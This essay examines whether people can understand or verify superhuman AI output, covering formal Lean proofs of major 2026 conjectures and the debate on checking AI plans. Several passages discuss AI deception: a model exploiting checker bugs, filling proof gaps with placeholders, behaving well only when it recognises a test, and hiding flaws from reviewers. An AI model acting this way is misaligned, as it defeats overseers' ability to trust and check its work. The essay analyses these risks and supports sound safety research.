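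People already had concepts of length and variety, so the demonstration shows only that a model can learn a new word. It is harder for people to learn words for a model's concepts. An English speaker can quickly learn the separate everyday Russian words for light blue and dark blue because the difference is visible, but people can't see a pattern in a network's activations in the same way. A word for such a pattern is only a label unless it comes with examples from which people learn to predict when the pattern will occur.

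The second proposal is to have the model do the teaching. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt, Nanda and others describe a conversation in which a model infers what its user already understands and adapts its explanations to that. Its success would depend on what the user learns. Such a model would have an advantage over AlphaZero, which could only show the grandmasters its moves, not answer their questions.

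But a model's account of itself may be wrong even if the student finds it clear. The model may leave out what actually produces its answers, just as a cyclist explaining how to stay upright may leave out what actually keeps the bicycle balanced. The paper acknowledges that this approach gives up completeness and is less suitable for high-stakes cases in which the model might be deceptive. The approach works better for learning about chess or biology from a cooperative model, where people can test what they have learned in practice, than for finding out whether the model is cooperative.

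Hubinger hopes that AI assistants could do the understanding instead of people. People could use the assistants' explanations without having to explain the assistants themselves, but an explanation of a truly alien concept would still have to end in predictions that people can check.

### Options that nobody has thought of

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that if an AI has options people cannot conceive of, they may be unable to tell it what to do about those options.

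Arbital's example of an air conditioner in the 11th century shows how this could happen. A ruler of that time could have asked for a cool hall without being able to imagine a compressor. The request would have been clear, and the ruler could have felt whether the machine worked. But the ruler could not have listed every condition they would have wanted the machine to meet. Some of the gases that people later used for cooling damaged the ozone layer, and a ruler who had heard of neither could not have forbidden this. An instruction to "do no harm" would technically cover it, but the AI would have to decide what counts as harm and how much harm to accept in exchange for a cool hall.

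One answer is that the AI could explain the consequences before acting. The ruler would not need to learn chemistry to understand that the machine will, over many years, make sunlight more dangerous for people far away. Patients already decide this way when a doctor explains the risks of an operation they could not have thought of themselves. This weakens Conitzer's argument considerably if the AI is honest and there is time to talk. But an action can have thousands of consequences, and the AI has to choose which ones to mention. A patient who doubts the doctor's choice can ask another doctor, but people may have only another AI to ask about an option that no human could conceive of.

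Fully explaining the AI's mechanism would not remove the difficulty either. Deep Blue's programmers knew every rule it followed but could not have listed the moves it would find. They did not need to, because the rules of chess limited what it could do and checkmate showed whether it had succeeded.

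## Computer-checked AI proofs: verified before they are understood

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate without understanding how the winner found it. Similarly, a computer can verify a mathematical proof by checking that every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that specialists had attempted for decades, and in several cases people knew that a proof was correct before anyone understood it.

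### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that readers can fill in, whereas a formal proof includes every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which in practice takes a computer. Lean, the program mathematicians most often use for this, checks every step with a small core called the kernel. Proofs can cite results from Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 formally proved theorems.

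Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, and turning his proof into a formal one took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The formal proof has 13 million lines.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line version about natural numbers in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

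People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof. People can also misread what a formal proof covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies, though OpenAI never said that it did.

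Some statements are hard to check because they rest on so many definitions. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its definitions take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because most wrong definitions would have made the statement false.

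Lean's kernel can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI do this unless somebody asked it to. Developers responded by writing more checkers, since a bug in one would probably not occur in the others, and by building checkers that are formally proven correct.

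Even when Lean accepts a proof, the written version may be a different argument. Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not match the written proof (their paper is described in Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A mathematician who studies the written proof may therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

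### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose you need two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,022,117. If you try dividing by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, you will succeed on the 169th attempt, with 1,009. If a friend tells you that the answer is 1,009 × 1,013, you can check it with one multiplication, whether the friend calculated it or guessed.

The difference is much greater for larger numbers. In 2020 researchers found the two factors of a 250-digit number, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computation on one processor core. A computer can check their answer in far less than a second, and a person could do it with pencil and paper in a few days.

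Computer scientists call the problems a computer can solve quickly P, and those whose solutions it can check quickly NP. Most believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that solutions to some problems are fundamentally harder to find than to check. As of late November 2026, nobody had proved that P and NP are different. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved, on the same day, an algebraic version of the conjecture, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the original.

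Formal proofs, like factorizations, can be much easier to check than to find. Lean only has to check the steps it is given, while whoever looks for a proof may have to explore a vast number of dead ends. But many true claims have no quick check. To confirm that a chess move is the best one, such as a move from an endgame table, you may have to examine most of the alternatives yourself.

### The four-colour theorem

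Long before 2026, mathematicians argued about proofs that nobody can read. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer. Under this theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour.

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that, whichever arrangement it contains, one can shrink the map, colour the smaller version with four colours, and extend that colouring to the original. So the original doesn't need five colours, and no such map exists. People could follow this plan, but they needed a computer to work through all the arrangements.

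The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this proof changed what "proof" means. On the traditional view, a mathematician must be able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and see that it is correct. Nobody could do that here, so belief in the theorem rested partly on trust that the computer had worked properly, much as belief in an experimental result rests on trust in the equipment. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveying is how people find out that something is a proof, and isn't part of what makes it one.

 

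Teller's reply seems right, since whether each step follows does not depend on whether anyone can read them all. People can also miss errors in a proof they can read in full. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. The computer proof has held up better, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of it in the proof assistant Coq.

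This settled whether the theorem is true, but the mathematician William Thurston thought few people had doubted the theorem. He wrote in 1994 that the controversy reflected a desire to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem is true. Most complaints about the AI proofs of 2026 come from the same desire.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Suppose a puzzle has many unknown digits and clues such as "y is 3 more than x", where counting wraps from 9 to 0. Each clue is "unique" in that one digit determines the other. If all the clues are consistent, you can solve the puzzle easily by guessing a value for x, following the clues from there, and trying another value if you reach a contradiction. If a few clues are wrong, this method can fail, because one wrong clue spoils everything you deduce from it.

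Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that when each unknown in such a puzzle has enough possible values, it is "NP-hard" even to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the clues can hold together from those in which at most 1% can. This means that a fast method for doing so would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The conjecture implies that many standard approximation methods are the best possible. One such method divides a network into two groups, aiming to cut as many links between them as possible, and always cuts at least about 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

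On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof as part of a set of 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems it received. That rate is low, but the best people had solved none of these problems.

The Unique Games proof came with Lean code, which made Aaronson fairly sure it was correct when he wrote *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) the next day. Humans appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs by then. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. She had to ask an OpenAI model what one central component was supposed to achieve, and the model pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

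Moshkovitz could already say what was new. Proofs in this area use codes, which spread a message over many bits so that checking only a few of them can reveal errors. Specialists knew of a "long code" and a "short code", but this proof introduces what she called a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. She also called it "alien craziness", but added that people had a lot to learn from the aliens, and she suspected that a more natural proof might exist. So "alien" here meant that the proof was unfamiliar on the first evening, a much weaker claim than that people could never understand it.

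It is unclear how long experts took to follow the whole proof. Twelve days after the release, Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, was still predicting that people would eventually read, understand and, if necessary, fix the new proofs, and that this would take time. Gasarch also mentions that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one, and wonders why OpenAI had not done the same.

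Part of the difficulty therefore came from the writing rather than the mathematics. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that whoever proves a theorem must at least explain which steps are new and which are well known, and accuses OpenAI of ignoring this duty. If a human had written such a paper, a journal would have sent it back for revision.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

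A much more successful example concerns a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The best-known quantum method, for factoring large numbers, works because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern. The conjecture implies that on random inputs, which almost never have such a pattern, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

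The conjecture itself is about polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the squared change in f when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only for the half of inputs where x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.04 × ½, or 0.02. The conjecture says that if f varies a reasonable amount, at least one bit must have a reasonably large influence, however many bits there are. The minimum size of that influence depends only on how much f varies and on its degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term.

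The probability that a quantum computer outputs yes is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most twice the number of looks. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit. When no influential bit is left, the conjecture guarantees that the polynomial is nearly constant, so the ordinary computer can estimate the probability of a yes.

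The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on November 6. Its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had found the proof on the third day of a run, and Lean accepted it. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), posted two days later, gives two reasons for believing the proof: it has a Lean certificate, and human experts had already gone through it and understood it. Four of them, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, had written an exposition. Aaronson had known about the proof for several weeks, so the experts probably needed weeks rather than months. Aaronson himself did not yet understand the proof of his own conjecture.

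The four experts were well prepared, since they had proved a special case in August. They told PSI that the proof extends several existing lines of work and brings them together "in a rather magical way". The combination was therefore the main novelty, and people who already know the parts can learn it faster than an unfamiliar code. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years.

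Lean would not have accepted one lemma in an earlier human attempt to prove the same conjecture, which shows why the certificate was useful. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced that proof in 2019, and Aaronson wrote about it in a post, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. According to an update to the post, they withdrew the proof after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in the lemma.

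### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but irregularly. A standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only 38,263. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, but it is equivalent to saying that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million.

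On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of a more general version of the hypothesis. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times as many as Mathlib. Reading one line every five seconds for eight hours a day, a person would need about eight years to finish it. There is no readable paper. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

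It took the Lean community about a day to confirm that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describe four checks, which follow Buzzard's questions:

| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
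| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the statement with the theorem in the code |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

Formal proofs show that two of these checkers cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The checks also ran on a plain export of the proof, so any malicious code among the 17 million lines could not interfere with them.

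By November 22, nobody had understood the proof and mathematicians had only a rough idea of what it contained, according to KIberblick's German news report *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this one last. Torres reports that Tao could see at first glance that the proof draws on much of the Langlands program, a web of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to other fields. Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas, according to Torres.

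In 1976, people understood the plan of the four-colour proof and used a computer to check the cases. They don't yet understand the plan of the Riemann proof, but they have had the proof for only two days, so it is too early to conclude that they never will.

People can read a long proof without knowing whether it is correct. A readable proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day Alpöge released his proof. Torres reports that Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

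The Riemann proof is weaker evidence than OpenAI's October results about what AI can do alone. An expert guided Claude through months of work on the proof, whereas most of the October results came from a single prompt.

### An explained proof and an unexplained prover

Explaining an AI system's output does not explain how the system produced it. A person who follows the exposition of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof knows why the conjecture is true, but nobody can say which parts of the model's network led it to combine those lines of work, or what alternatives it evaluated.

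Human mathematicians also often cannot say where an idea came from, and for mathematics this hardly matters. But a correct proof is no evidence that the model that produced it is honest when nobody checks its work, just as giving someone the correct factors of a number is no evidence of having obtained them honestly.

The proofs count against the claim that people cannot explain anything a superhuman system does. An AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture after specialists had failed for years, and within weeks people could explain the argument to one another. A defender of the claim could correctly reply that people can explain the proof but not the AI's ability to find it. But then the claim is only about the network's internal workings, and the difficulty of understanding superhuman results no longer supports it.

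The year's first major result also supports this. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set of a given size can be exactly one unit apart. Park (2026) reports in *Automation Without Understanding* that nine mathematicians published a paper the same day, verifying the argument and explaining it in terms people could follow. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), people substantially improved the result within weeks, which they could hardly have done without understanding it.

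### Is a proof enough?

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

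The idea of a proxy makes sense because of how mathematicians choose their problems. A problem becomes famous when known methods fail, so whoever solves it usually has to invent a method that others can use elsewhere. Tao (2026) gave the Navier–Stokes problem as an example in posts on Mastodon. Solving it would not transform weather forecasting, because engineers already know from experience how well their simulations work. The problem's value lay in the progress it might inspire, and Tao feared that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances.

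That fear has some basis, because students are less likely to spend years on a problem that already has an answer. But an AI's proof can also give people ideas, as the Aaronson–Ambainis proof did for those who wrote the exposition. The outcome seems to depend on whether somebody explains the proof, and companies that release hundreds of proofs at once leave most of the explaining to others.

Park, a mathematician, distinguishes a proof, which is a product, from understanding, which is a capacity. He argues that automated systems eventually fail in unforeseen ways, and that only people who understand the subject can then find out why. Formal checking also depends on such people. When one team used an AI to formalise the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, the AI filled gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Park adds that researchers could decode the small network that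 does modular addition only because they already knew the mathematics of waves and recognised it in the weights. If people stop learning mathematics because machines do it better, they may also lose the ability to explain the machines.

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), a commentary in *Nature Reviews Physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz argued instead that scientists need not demand explanations from machines, since human understanding may be neither achievable nor necessary for progress.

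The Riemann proof gives this view some support. Many earlier theorems assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them became unconditional as soon as the checkers finished, although nobody understood the proof. But mathematicians could accept it without an explanation only because they had a formal proof. In most of science, researchers rely instead on a record of successful predictions, which may not hold under new conditions, as with the retinal network that did worse on diseased eyes. Schwartz's view is therefore most convincing where checking is strongest, and the medallists are right that even there, researchers without explanations would soon have little idea which questions to ask next.

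### From proofs to plans

It is harder to say whether people could check an AI's plans as they check its proofs. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI and safe for people to use after checking it. He reasoned that such a plan would have to exploit facts people do not know, since otherwise they could have made it themselves, and that they therefore could not work out all its consequences.

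Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his view, checking is far easier than inventing in practically every area of research and development, so people could evaluate an AI's safety research even if they could not have produced it.

The 2026 proofs support Christiano's view that people can sometimes check results they could not have found. Nobody could have written the Riemann proof unaided, and by Vinge's principle nobody could have predicted its steps, but people confirmed it in a day. The proofs are much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's conclusion, which is about outputs that change the world, because it is hard to think of a theorem whose proof would make the world safe from AI.

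A plan also lacks most of what made the Riemann proof easy to check. As with proving that an AI system is safe, nobody can state exactly what counts as a good outcome, and the model of the world may omit an important fact. Park proposes that AI systems put the claims behind important decisions into a form that machines can check, but concedes that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question.

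Christiano's comparison between checking and inventing is also not quite the one that matters for safety, because people who have to decide whether to use an AI's plan need checking to be easy enough for them, not just easier than planning. A chemist can design a new drug in months, but trials to find out whether it is safe may take years. Inventing a drug that is known to work is still harder than checking it, because it includes the trials, but that doesn't make the trials any shorter.

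Deception makes the difference larger. Lean checks a proof the same way whether or not its author is honest, so a dishonest author gains nothing unless the statement is wrong or the checker has a bug. People reviewing a plan lack this protection. They are used to accidental mistakes, but an AI that wanted to mislead them could put the flaw where they were least likely to look.

Some AI contributions to safety research are easier to check than others. If an AI proposes a theorem about neural networks, Lean can check the proof, and if it proposes an experiment, other researchers can repeat it. But if it recommends a training method for producing honest models, good test results may not be enough, because a dishonest model could behave well whenever it recognised a test. People would then need some explanation of how the model works internally, or a safeguard that works even if the model is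 dishonest.
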